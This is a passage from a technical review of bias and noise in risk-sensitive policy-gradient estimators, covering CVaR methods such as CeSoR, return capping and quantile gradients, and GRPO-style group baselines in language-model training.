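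Reusing episodes introduces bias even when the weights are exact. After the first update, the policy depends on the episodes used to compute that update, so those episodes are no longer independent of it. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025) identifies this dependence as the main difficulty in analysing methods that reuse episodes. *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a bias bound that grows with the age of the reused episodes.

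Some researchers accept a larger bias and drop the importance weights altogether. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) shows that this bias is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a mild bias as benign compared with the noise of full weighting. That judgement is about training on average reward, but with a risk penalty and uncentred returns, the bias from clipping or dropping the weights can be far larger than the gradient itself.

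### An experiment that would separate bias from noise

A controlled test should fix the objective and λ and vary only the errors in the gradient. The 2023 maze is small enough for this. Without discounting, each episode's return is a whole number within a limited range, so a program can track the probability of every combination of position, time and accumulated reward, and calculate the exact gradient of the mean-variance objective.

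The experimenter could then add each error separately:

- To add bias without noise, calculate the exact bias of the plug-in estimate for some batch size, such as 2, 10 or 50 episodes, and add this fixed vector to the gradient. It needs recalculating after each update because it depends on the policy.
- To add noise without bias, run separate episodes with the current policy and add a multiple of their average score. Scores average to zero, so this changes only the noise, and the multiplier sets its size.

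Every combination of bias and noise should get the same starting policies, number of updates and choice of learning rates. The results should include the exact value of the objective as well as the share of episodes on the safe route, because an agent that often takes the safe route can still have high variance if it occasionally fails to reach the goal.

A second stage could replace the artificial errors with real estimators: the plug-in estimate, the split batch and the leave-one-out mean. The experimenter can measure their noise as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, by computing many gradient estimates from different batches and summing the variances of the gradient components. Running the estimators on the same saved policies would prevent differences in the policies' behaviour from affecting the comparison.

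The test should include short and long training runs because, under the simple model, the answer depends on the number of updates. It should also vary the direction of the bias. A bias that shrinks the penalty gradient by 10% has the same effect as reducing λ by 10%. But the plug-in estimate from two episodes contains no variance penalty on average, so reducing the noise would not make an agent trained on it cautious.

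## How do CVaR methods cope with learning from only the worst episodes?

A CVaR gradient is noisy partly because it uses only a small part of the data. At level α, only about αn of the n episodes in a batch fall in the tail, and the tail episode at the empirical quantile has zero weight. The update therefore depends on 19 episodes when n = 400 and α = 0.05, and on only one when n = 20 and α = 0.1.

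Episodes outside the tail can reduce the noise a little if the agent subtracts a baseline from every episode's weight, not only the weights in the tail. In the earlier example of uniform returns with α = 0.1 and a known quantile, subtracting the average weight lowers the variance by 13%, and subtracting the best constant lowers it by 20%. But all episodes above the quantile still get the same weight, so the agent learns no more from an excellent episode than from a mediocre one.

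### When the tail is flat

The gradient vanishes if all the returns in the tail are equal. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* calls this a tail barrier and shows how long it can last. Suppose the worst 25% of episodes all have the same return, α is 0.05 and each batch has 400 episodes. On average, 100 episodes in a batch have that lowest return, and the gradient estimate is zero unless fewer than 20 do. The probability that this happens even once in a million updates is less than one in ten million. Until it does, the policy doesn't change and the agent doesn't learn from its successes, which the paper calls "blindness to success".

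A biased estimator can help the agent get unstuck, but an unbiased one would not, because the true gradient is also zero. Suppose an agent fails with probability p = 0.25, α is 0.1 and each batch has 20 episodes. About one batch in 47 contains exactly one failure, and the estimate from that batch pushes p down. Averaged over all batches, the estimated gradient with respect to p is −0.04 instead of zero. This push is in a useful direction but weak compared with the gradient of −10 that would apply if p were below α. With 400 episodes per batch, it practically disappears. Most of the remedies below deliberately create a stronger push of this kind.

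### Harder conditions and a gradual schedule

The 2022 paper's remedy is CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk), which separates bad luck from bad decisions. The agent should see unlucky conditions more often, but also see what its best decisions achieve in them.

In the paper's Guarded Maze, a short route to the goal passes a guard who is present in 20% of episodes and demands a random payment averaging 32. The expected payment per crossing is 6.4, which is less than the penalty for the extra steps on the long route. But in the worst 5% of crossings, the average payment is about 76, so the long route has the better CVaR. The standard CVaR agent took the long route in up to half of its training episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%. Most of the worst episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal and had the same return, −32.

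CeSoR's first component is a schedule for the tail level. At update m of M, it uses

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α)m/(0.8M)).

Training starts by optimizing the mean return (α′ = 1) and lowers α′ to the target level α over the first 80% of updates. With α = 0.05 and 250 updates, α′ is 0.525 after 100 updates and 0.05 from update 200 on. While α′ is larger than the flat part of the tail, some successful episodes affect the gradient.

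The second component changes the conditions in which the agent trains. The designer chooses which conditions can be adjusted, such as the guard's probability and average payment. After each batch, the cross-entropy method fits a distribution to the conditions in the worst episodes, then draws 80% of the next batch from this harder distribution and 20% from the original one. To correct for the change, CeSoR weights each episode by the probability of its conditions under the original distribution, divided by their probability under the distribution they were drawn from. This ratio doesn't involve the agent's actions, so it avoids the long products that make policy ratios noisy.

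If the quantile were known, sampling only from the tail would divide the variance by at least 1/α. In an ordinary batch, tail episodes have weight (G − q)/α and all others have weight zero, whereas every episode in a batch drawn entirely from the tail has weight G − q. The average contribution is the same in both batches, but the average squared contribution is α times as large in the tail batch. In practice, CeSoR reduces the variance by less, because changing the conditions can only approximate sampling from the tail.

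The two components affect bias differently. The schedule follows the gradient of CVaR at the wrong level for most of training, and this bias ends when α′ reaches α. The paper proves that from then on the bias is at most of order n^(−1/2), the same order as for the standard estimator. This proof, like the original, assumes continuous returns, so it doesn't cover a flat tail.

The proof also leaves out two practical problems. CeSoR estimates the quantile only from the episodes with original conditions. In the Guarded Maze, this estimate is the fourth-lowest of 80 returns. The fraction of returns below it has a standard deviation of 0.024, compared with 0.011 for an estimate from all 400 returns. The program also clips the probability ratios to between 0.2 and 5. This gives too much weight to conditions that the sampler has made common and too little to those it has made rare, so the agent trains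 for a somewhat harder environment than the real one.

In the Guarded Maze, CeSoR learned the long route, but it needed both the schedule and the sampler. With the schedule alone, the agent learned the short route, and with the sampler alone it remained stuck. In a driving task with α = 0.01, the agent had to follow an erratic car that braked hard in only about 4% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% relative to the baselines, while the standard CVaR agent did worse than an agent that ignored risk. In a third task, the agent rented servers to handle user requests, with rare surges in demand. CeSoR kept five servers and added more when needed, while the standard CVaR agent kept eight at all times.

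CeSoR requires control over the training conditions. A simulator often allows this, but many environments do not.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, removed this requirement by changing the policy instead. They observed that many tasks call for caution in only a few states. A driver on an empty road, for example, can drive normally. Their policy is

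π(a|s) = w(s) π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) πₙ(a|s),

where πₙ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w. A separate algorithm trains πₙ to maximise the mean return, using every stored episode.

The CVaR part has the same bias as before and still uses only the tail of each batch. The mixture helps because πₙ raises returns, which can move the agent out of a flat tail. The mixture can still represent any policy, because w can equal 1. But updates to πₙ follow the mean return, so they can lower CVaR wherever w is less than 1.

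The mixture method worked well in a maze where the safe and risky routes required different actions only near the start. The experimenters supplied the optimal risk-neutral policy, and the trained agent used π′ mainly around the starting square. The standard CVaR gradient was zero for most of training. In LunarLander with α = 0.1, the mixture agent earned about as much as a risk-neutral agent and landed on the safe side more often. In the robot tasks HalfCheetah and Ant, the mixture agent moved away from the noisy region, while the standard CVaR agent stayed near its starting point. In InvertedPendulum, the standard CVaR method also learned a good policy.

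Later work gives reasons to be cautious about these results. In 2026, Luo and Delage repeated the LunarLander test with α = 0.2 and 20 episodes per update instead of 30, and found only a marginal improvement over the standard method. They left out HalfCheetah and Ant because agents there can earn high returns by wandering near the origin, which makes it hard to tell whether they are avoiding risk.

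### Predicting which episodes will end in the tail

Another approach assigns credit to parts of an episode before its outcome is known. If two episodes are identical up to some point and one later ends badly, the shared part should count equally in both. *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024) does this by replacing the outcome with a prediction.

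They work with costs. Let C be the total cost of an episode, Cₜ the cost at step t, and η the threshold above which the worst fraction α of total costs lie. The standard method counts Cₜ fully if C ends up at or above η and ignores it otherwise. Kim and Min multiply Cₜ by Qₜ, the probability that C will reach η given everything up to and including step t. Averaging over what happens later gives

E[QₜCₜ] = E[Cₜ, counting only episodes with C ≥ η],

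so the expected total is unchanged. A separate model learns to predict Qₜ from the current state and the cost so far, using all episodes. An ordinary policy gradient then trains the policy on the reweighted costs.

Kim and Min proved that the reweighted cost at each step has no more variance than the original, though this does not guarantee a less noisy gradient. They measured the gradient variance in a card game based on blackjack, with α = 0.1:

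| Policy | Predictive method | Same method without predictions | Standard CVaR gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the mean return | 33.66 | 97.59 | 96.92 |
| Best for CVaR | 6.71 | 24.01 | 24.67 |

The variance was about a third of the others' in the first case and just over a quarter in the second. These figures don't account for differences in average gradient length, but the predictive method also found the CVaR-optimal policy faster with the same learning rate and batches of 16 games.

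Kim and Min also proved that their gradient estimate is unbiased, but only for the reweighted objective with the threshold and prediction model held fixed, whose gradient is not the CVaR gradient. In a one-step task, Q is 1 if C ≥ η and 0 otherwise, so the estimate weights S by C for episodes in the tail, while the correct weight is C − η. The estimate lacks the quantile baseline η, and without it the estimated CVaR gradient can have the wrong sign.

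Kim and Min's full algorithm includes correction terms for changes in the threshold and the model, each with a multiplier. In the one-step task, the correction changes the weight to C − λ, where λ is the threshold's multiplier, so the estimate is exact if λ = η. They fixed the multipliers at 0.3 in the card game and at zero in a stock-trading experiment. The trading strategy earned a higher cumulative return than the alternatives, but cumulative return does not measure how well it controlled the tail.

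The missing baseline matters most when rewards are positive. Multiplying a positive reward by the probability of ending in the tail rewards the agent for getting into the tail. In Luo and Delage's tests, the predictive method failed in a maze and in LunarLander. In InvertedPendulum, it earned high returns but didn't consistently avoid the noisy region. They attribute the maze failure to the predictions being hard to learn. The missing baseline could also have contributed if their program used only the reweighted rewards, as their description suggests.

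### Capping high returns

*Return Capping* (2025) trains on every episode but caps high returns. It maximises E[min(G, c)], where the cap c is the α-quantile of the return under the CVaR-optimal policy. This is the auxiliary-variable formula for CVaR with ν fixed at its final value, so with a correct cap, the CVaR-optimal policy also maximises the capped objective. As with any fixed ν, one episode is enough for an unbiased gradient estimate. If rewards are not discounted, an implementation can also split the capped return into per-step rewards and use a critic.

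For a given threshold c, capping returns at c gives the same average gradient as discarding the episodes above it. Since min(G, c) = c − max(c − G, 0), the two weights differ only by the constant c, which has no effect on the average gradient. The choice of threshold makes a larger difference. Early in training, almost every return is below the cap, so the agent learns from almost every episode. As the policy improves, the fraction below the cap shrinks towards α. The cap therefore lowers the effective tail level automatically, whereas CeSoR uses a fixed schedule.

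Return capping requires the designer to know or estimate the cap before finding the optimal policy. A cap that is too high makes the objective more like the mean return, and one that is below every return leaves no gradient. *Return Capping* reports significant improvements over standard CVaR methods in several environments, but results in some were sensitive to the minimum cap.

Luo and Delage tested the method in a maze, setting the cap at 0, the return of the safe route. The method earned high returns but did not find the safe route in every run, possibly because the difference between the safe and risky routes is small compared with the gain from reaching the goal at all. An agent that never reaches the goal gets −100, while the risky route has a capped average of roughly −11. Under CVaR with α = 0.1, the risky route would score about −50.

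### Adding quantile gradients

The method that Luo and Delage proposed starts from the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles in the tail. They maximise

(1 − ω) CVaR + ω E[quantile at a random level β],

where β is uniform between 0 and α and ω is between 0 and 1. The two terms are equal, so changing ω does not change the objective. It only changes how the program estimates the gradient.

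The quantile term can use every episode because it relies on a value function that predicts several quantiles of the future return from each state. In the experiments, a network predicted ten quantiles, and every outcome, good or bad, helps train all of them. For the quantile at level β, the program raises its prediction by an amount proportional to β when the observed value is higher and lowers it by an amount proportional to 1 − β when the observed value is lower. The prediction settles where a fraction β of outcomes fall below it.

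The program uses these predictions to judge each action as follows:

1. At the start of the episode, draw a level β and take the predicted quantile at that level as the target return.
2. After each reward, subtract it from the target to find how much the agent still needs. With discounting, also divide the result by the discount factor.
3. Use the quantiles predicted for the new state to find the probability that the agent will fall short of this remaining target.
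4. Give the action a positive weight if this probability has fallen and a negative weight if it has risen.

Suppose the target is −20 and the agent has a 10% chance of missing it. An action earns a reward of −5, so the agent needs at least −15 from then on. If the predicted chance of missing this is now 30%, the action gets a weight of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. If the chance is 5%, the weight is +0.05. Actions get such weights even in episodes that end well above the quantile. Kim and Min use the same kind of prediction, but here the program rewards the agent for reducing the predicted probability.

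This update does not exactly follow the gradient of the stated objective. With perfect predictions, it gives the gradient of each quantile multiplied by the density of returns there, so averaging over β gives too little weight to quantiles in sparse parts of the tail. Apart from a constant, the total weight on an episode is −(α − F)/α if F is below α and zero otherwise, where F is the fraction of returns below that episode's return. The weight depends on the episode's rank in the tail but not on how bad its return is. This limits the noise from extreme returns, but a catastrophe counts no more than a less severe outcome of the same rank. The balance also depends on the units of reward, since multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the CVaR gradient by 10 but leaves these weights unchanged.

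Perfect predictions would not solve the problem of a flat tail, where the worst episodes all have the same return, because the true quantiles there don't change with the policy. Imperfect predictions can solve it. If the predicted quantile is even slightly above that lowest return, every failed episode falls short of it and every successful one reaches it, which gives the agent a clear signal. The network makes this likely because it forces each predicted quantile to be higher than the one before.

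Luo and Delage note that it is unknown whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting policy. To address this, they reduce ω to zero during training, which turns the method into the standard CVaR gradient. They started at ω = 0.5. In LunarLander, they held it there for the first 40% of training and then lowered it gradually. In InvertedPendulum, they switched it to zero after 25% of training. In the maze, they kept it at 0.5 throughout.

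The comparison used 20 episodes per update and ten random seeds. In the maze, with α = 0.1, the standard method failed, while the combined method quickly and reliably found the safe route. In LunarLander, with α = 0.2, the combined method had the highest CVaR and was the only one whose rate of safe landings approached 100%. In InvertedPendulum, the standard method avoided the noisy region but learned slowly, while the combined method earned high returns and was strongly risk-averse.

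The small batches put the standard method at a disadvantage, because it learned from at most one episode per batch in the maze and three in the other tasks. It also had no value function. The results therefore show that the combined method is better when episodes are scarce, but they don't separate the benefit of the quantile term from that of the value function.

### Which methods keep the original objective?

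| Method | Objective it follows | Added bias | How it reduces noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeSoR's sampler | CVaR | Clipped probability ratios | More episodes from the tail |
| CeSoR's schedule | CVaR at higher levels, then at α | Ends after 80% of training | A larger tail early on |
| Mixture policy | CVaR for π′ and w, mean return for πₙ | None in the CVaR estimate itself | Not directly |
| Predictive gradients | Reweighted costs | Wrong multipliers, threshold or predictions | Predictions replace final outcomes |
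| Return capping | CVaR, if the cap is right | Wrong cap | More episodes below the threshold, and a critic |
| Quantile gradients | A rank-based version of CVaR, then CVaR if ω falls to zero | Missing densities and errors in the predictions | A critic trained on every episode |

Of these methods, only CeSoR's sampler reduces noise by collecting more relevant data while keeping CVaR as the objective throughout. But as the Guarded Maze showed, the sampler alone can't get learning started when the worst episodes all have the same return. The agent then has to follow something other than the CVaR gradient for a while, which introduces some bias.

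CeSoR's schedule and the decaying quantile term both remove this bias later in training. By then the policy should have left the flat region, but the CVaR gradient again depends on only a few episodes per batch. Larger batches are more useful then than at the start, when the agent still learns from most of its episodes.

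## Do the same biases arise when language models are trained on groups of sampled answers?

When policy gradients train a language model, the prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or part of one) is an action, and the finished answer is an episode. The return is usually a single reward for the whole answer, often 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Each prompt has its own reward distribution, whose mean μ the algorithm needs as a baseline. A critic could predict μ, but that would mean training and storing a second large network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, avoids the need for a critic by sampling n answers to the same prompt and subtracting the group's average reward from each reward. The original version also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average causes almost no problems, but dividing by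 the standard deviation changes the objective.

### Subtracting the group mean

Comparing each answer's reward with the leave-one-out mean, the average reward of the other answers, gives an unbiased gradient. Including the answer's own reward in the mean shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of (n − 1)/n, to 87.5% of its true length with eight answers. If every prompt has the same number of answers, this only changes the step size. That can still matter if training adds a separate penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the penalty's gradient does not shrink by the same factor.

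Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, showed that the leave-one-out estimate is a U-statistic. With Gᵢ and Sᵢ for the reward and score of answer i, it is the average over all pairs of answers of

½ (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)(Gᵢ − Gⱼ).

In classical theory, the group-based estimator's error consists of the error of an ideal estimator that knows μ for each prompt and a remainder from estimating μ within the group. As the group grows, the remainder shrinks faster than the ideal estimator's error. In a test on 500 arithmetic questions, the group-based estimator came close to the ideal one with groups of eight answers.

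Training also samples the prompts themselves. With B prompts and n answers to each, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the mean squared error of the gradient as

c₁/B + c₂/(Bn) + c₃/(Bn(n − 1)).

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, c₂ is the noise that would remain if μ were known, and c₃ is the price of estimating μ. Suppose the total number of answers, Bn, is fixed. Larger groups then mean fewer prompts, which raises the first term and lowers the third. The best group size is

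n* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁).

Zhou and colleagues had derived √(c₃/c₁) from a slightly coarser formula, and argued that the best group size for a given task and model does not depend on the budget. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 1,024 answers per update. Groups of 32 gave the highest accuracy at every checkpoint except the first, though most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant.

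The measurements by Gong and colleagues help to explain why the differences were so small. Their estimates of c₃/c₁ ranged from 7 for the synthetic task of converting numbers between bases to 507 for a collection of competition problems. These ratios correspond to best group sizes of about 4 and 24. For GSM8K the ratio was 291, which gives a best size of 18, but according to the formula any size from 8 to 32 raises the error by only about 4% or less, and 64 raises it by about 10%. In base conversion, by contrast, groups of 64 have about five times the error of groups of 4.

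Gong and colleagues found that the best size also changes during training, so they re-estimate it from a small pilot sample, usually every 50 updates. This involves another trade-off between bias and noise. The obvious estimate of c₁ includes noise from the limited number of answers per prompt. With GSM8K's ratios and 16 answers per prompt, it averages about 22 times the true value, which would lead to groups of about 5 instead of 18. Subtracting the bias can make things worse, because the corrected estimate may be close to zero or negative, and the formula then gives enormous groups. They therefore keep the correction but choose the size that minimises a cautious upper estimate of the gradient error. This rule gave a lower average error than both alternatives at 27 of 30 pilot sizes.

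They also trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on ten mathematics benchmarks. The adaptive rule averaged 45.14%, compared with 40.81% to 44.47% for fixed group sizes from 4 to 64. Its 0.67-point advantage over the best fixed size is too small to mean much. Groups of 32 scored about three points below groups of 16 and 64, and a smooth effect of group size would not produce that dip, so scores probably vary by more than 0.67 points between training runs. Across their experiments, the rule added 7% to 10% to the training time.

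### Dividing by the standard deviation

For pass-or-fail rewards with success rate p, the mean reward is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). With a large group, GRPO therefore follows

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 arcsin(√p)],

as Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed. On a single prompt this makes no difference to the best policy, because 2·arcsin(√p) rises whenever p does. With many prompts, it changes which ones the model works on. A change in p counts twice as much as under the ordinary objective when p is 0.5, and ten times as much when p is 0.01 or 0.99.

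The function curves downwards below p = 0.5 and upwards above it. For two hard prompts, success rates of 20% and 20% score higher than 10% and 30%. For two easy prompts, 70% and 90% score higher than 80% and 80%. The objective therefore favours equal success rates across hard prompts and unequal rates across easy ones, even without an added risk penalty.

Since 1/√(p(1 − p)) is not a polynomial in p, no fixed group size gives an unbiased estimate of this gradient. Davis and Recht derived the exact objective for a finite group. The table shows the number that multiplies ∇p in the average gradient estimate. It uses their formula and omits the small constant that programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

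| Success rate | n = 2 | n = 8 | n = 64 | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.61 | 6.74 | 10.05 |

With two answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation puts no extra weight on hard prompts. Only a pair with one correct and one wrong answer is informative, and its standard deviation is always 0.5, so the division only rescales the ordinary gradient. With n answers per group, the multiplier for very hard prompts approaches √(n − 1), so changing the group size changes the objective as well as the noise. The error formula of Gong and colleagues avoids this complication because their algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation.

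Other weightings lead to other objectives. Davis and Recht showed that a group of n answers can give an unbiased gradient estimate for any polynomial in p of degree up to n, which agrees with the degree test. Averaging the scores of only the correct answers approximates the gradient of log p. The expected average is ∇p multiplied by (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p, while ∇log p is ∇p multiplied by 1/p. A random sample size removes this bias too. If the program keeps sampling until it finds a correct answer, the score of that answer is an unbiased estimate of ∇log p. This takes 1/p answers on average, so the prompts that log p emphasises most need many samples.

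Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. A model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximise them all. The choice matters when the model cannot do this, or when training stops early.

### An exponential objective for each prompt

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, chose a risk-sensitive objective deliberately. For each prompt they maximise

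(1/β) log E[exp(βG)],

which is entropic risk with a positive β, so the model seeks risk. Their aim is exploration. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few familiar kinds of answer, and training on the mean can reinforce these while rare, better ones die out. In a toy problem with 100 actions, they started the policy near an action worth 0.6. Ordinary training stayed there, while training with β of at least 4 found the best action, worth 1.

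Subtracting the constant 1/β as a baseline in the gradient of entropic risk gives each answer the weight, or advantage,

(1/β) (exp(βG)/E[exp(βG)] − 1).

E[exp(βG)] is unknown, so the program uses the average of exp(βG) over the same group. An unusually good answer then increases the denominator of its own weight, which reduces that weight.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the exact gradient is ∇p times (e^β − 1)/(β(1 + p(e^β − 1))). The next table compares this multiplier with its average in finite groups for β = 2, the value Jiang and colleagues recommend. The last column gives the results when each answer is left out of its own denominator.

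| Success rate | Exact | n = 2 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 8, answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 0.38 | 1.30 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.38 | 1.53 | 2.08 | 3.09 |

The bias is largest for the hard prompts that the method is meant to help. Under the exact objective, a change in the success rate p counts 3.9 times as much at 1% as at 50%. With groups of eight it counts only 2.2 times as much, and with pairs it counts the same at both rates. Leaving the answer out brings the ratio back up to 3.6. The remaining error in the gradient's length differs between prompts, so it still slightly changes their relative weight.

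Jiang and colleagues trained five models and compared the results with those from GRPO without the standard-deviation division. They measured pass@1, the chance that one answer is correct, and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for two of the models, which were trained on the same problems.

| Model | GRPO, pass@1 / pass@32 | Exponential objective, pass@1 / pass@32 |
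|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |

On the larger model, two methods that target pass@k directly reached 51.0 and 49.8 on pass@32, but their pass@1 was no better than GRPO's. Two of the other models still did no better than before training when given several hundred attempts. The study varied β but did not test the effect of the biased denominator. The table suggests that anyone who changes the group size should retune β.

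When rewards are pass-or-fail, seeking risk within a prompt amounts to caution across prompts. For a positive β, the objective is a concave function of p, so the same increase in p raises the objective more on a hard prompt than on an easy one. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) notes more generally that the objective is concave in the probabilities of the answers.

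### Where do CVaR and quantile methods get their threshold?

CVaR within a prompt has the opposite effect. With pass-or-fail rewards, it is constant whenever the failure rate is above α, so the hardest prompts contribute no gradient. Methods that penalise the bad tail of a language model's rewards therefore use graded rewards, such as a score for how harmful an answer is, or combine several prompts. They also need to estimate the threshold of the tail.

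The simplest choice of CVaR threshold is the empirical quantile of the current batch, as in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025). This is the standard CVaR estimator, so it has the same bias. If it were applied separately to each prompt, it would often give no gradient, because with α = 0.1 it needs more than ten answers per prompt.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a network to predict the threshold from the prompt and α. The prediction serves as the auxiliary variable ν, so the bias comes only from prediction errors. Because the policy also receives α as an input, users can choose the level of caution after training. In the experiments, one model trained this way performed about as well as models trained separately for each level.

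Their reward includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, c·log(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the answer's probabilities under the current and starting models. This penalty depends directly on the policy parameters, so differentiating it adds −cS to the gradient. The extra term averages to zero in ordinary training but not within the tail, so their update includes a correction of −(c/α)S for every answer at or below the threshold.

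*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight to the lowest 20% of scores, normal weight to those between the 20% and 80% quantiles, and none to the highest 20%. It carries its estimates of these two quantiles over from one update to the next. After each batch, it raises an estimate if too few scores fell below it and lowers it if too many did. Like other auxiliary variables, these estimates can lag behind the policy.

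Each answer either passes or fails, so bundling adds up the rewards for five different questions and treats the total as one score. This gives six possible scores instead of two, but the scores in the tail can still all be the same. If all five questions have a success rate below about 27%, more than a fifth of the bundles score zero, though the middle range can still provide a signal. Bundling also adds noise, because a correct answer gets a low weight if the other four are wrong. On two easier benchmarks, accuracy averaged 65.8% without bundling, 68.3% with bundles of five and 66.7% with bundles of ten.

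On six harder benchmarks, the method averaged 46.7%, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for the best alternative. A risk-seeking version improved faster at first but then fell behind. This result seems to conflict with that of Jiang and colleagues because the two studies define the upper tail differently. In Ren and colleagues' study, the upper tail is largely easy questions, while in Jiang and colleagues' study it is the rare successes on a single prompt. The successful method in each study puts more weight on hard questions.

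*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) replaces the group-mean baseline with a quantile of the group's rewards. With pass-or-fail rewards, the baseline is 0 if the group's success rate is at or below a cut-off and 1 if it is higher. Only correct answers then get nonzero weight on hard prompts, and only wrong ones on easy prompts. This biases the gradient because an answer's own reward can decide which baseline applies, and its weight is then zero whether it is right or wrong. With eight answers and a cut-off of 60%, the bias removes 27% of the average gradient at a success rate of 0.5 and almost none at 0.1, before any division by the standard deviation. Computing the quantile from only the other answers would remove the bias.

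de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, do without groups because some agents work in live systems that cannot be reset to the same starting point. They draw small batches of stored episodes and train on the best few in each, so the threshold is an order statistic of the batch. They show that this selection makes the method risk-seeking to a limited degree, which the batch size and the number kept control. It matched GRPO on a puzzle game and on a search task. They describe GRPO as risk-neutral, which fits the version without the division by the standard deviation.

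*OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a threshold by changing the objective. It sorts k rewards, gives each rank a fixed weight and maximises the expected weighted sum. Averaging the lowest two of ten rewards, for example, approximates CVaR at α = 0.2. The new objective is the expected value of a fixed function of k answers, so any group larger than k gives an unbiased gradient. For each answer, the method averages the weighted sum over all subsets of size k that contain it, then subtracts the average over those that do not. The difference sets that answer's weight in the gradient, and one sort is enough to compute the weights for the whole group. The objective is still biased relative to true CVaR. In the paper's tests, a larger k reduced this bias but made the gradient noisier.

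Parmas and colleagues' language-model experiments mostly reward the upper tail. Training on the average reward of the best two of four answers raised pass@256 over GRPO by 9.2 percentage points on Qwen3-4B-Base and by 2.2 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For pass-or-fail rewards with a success rate p of 10%, this objective multiplies ∇p by 1.94, while averaging the worst two of four multiplies it by 0.06. They also combined the two tails, rewarding correctness in the best two answers and penalising length in the longest two. The answers became much shorter with little loss of accuracy, while GRPO with a single combined reward collapsed into very short, poor answers.
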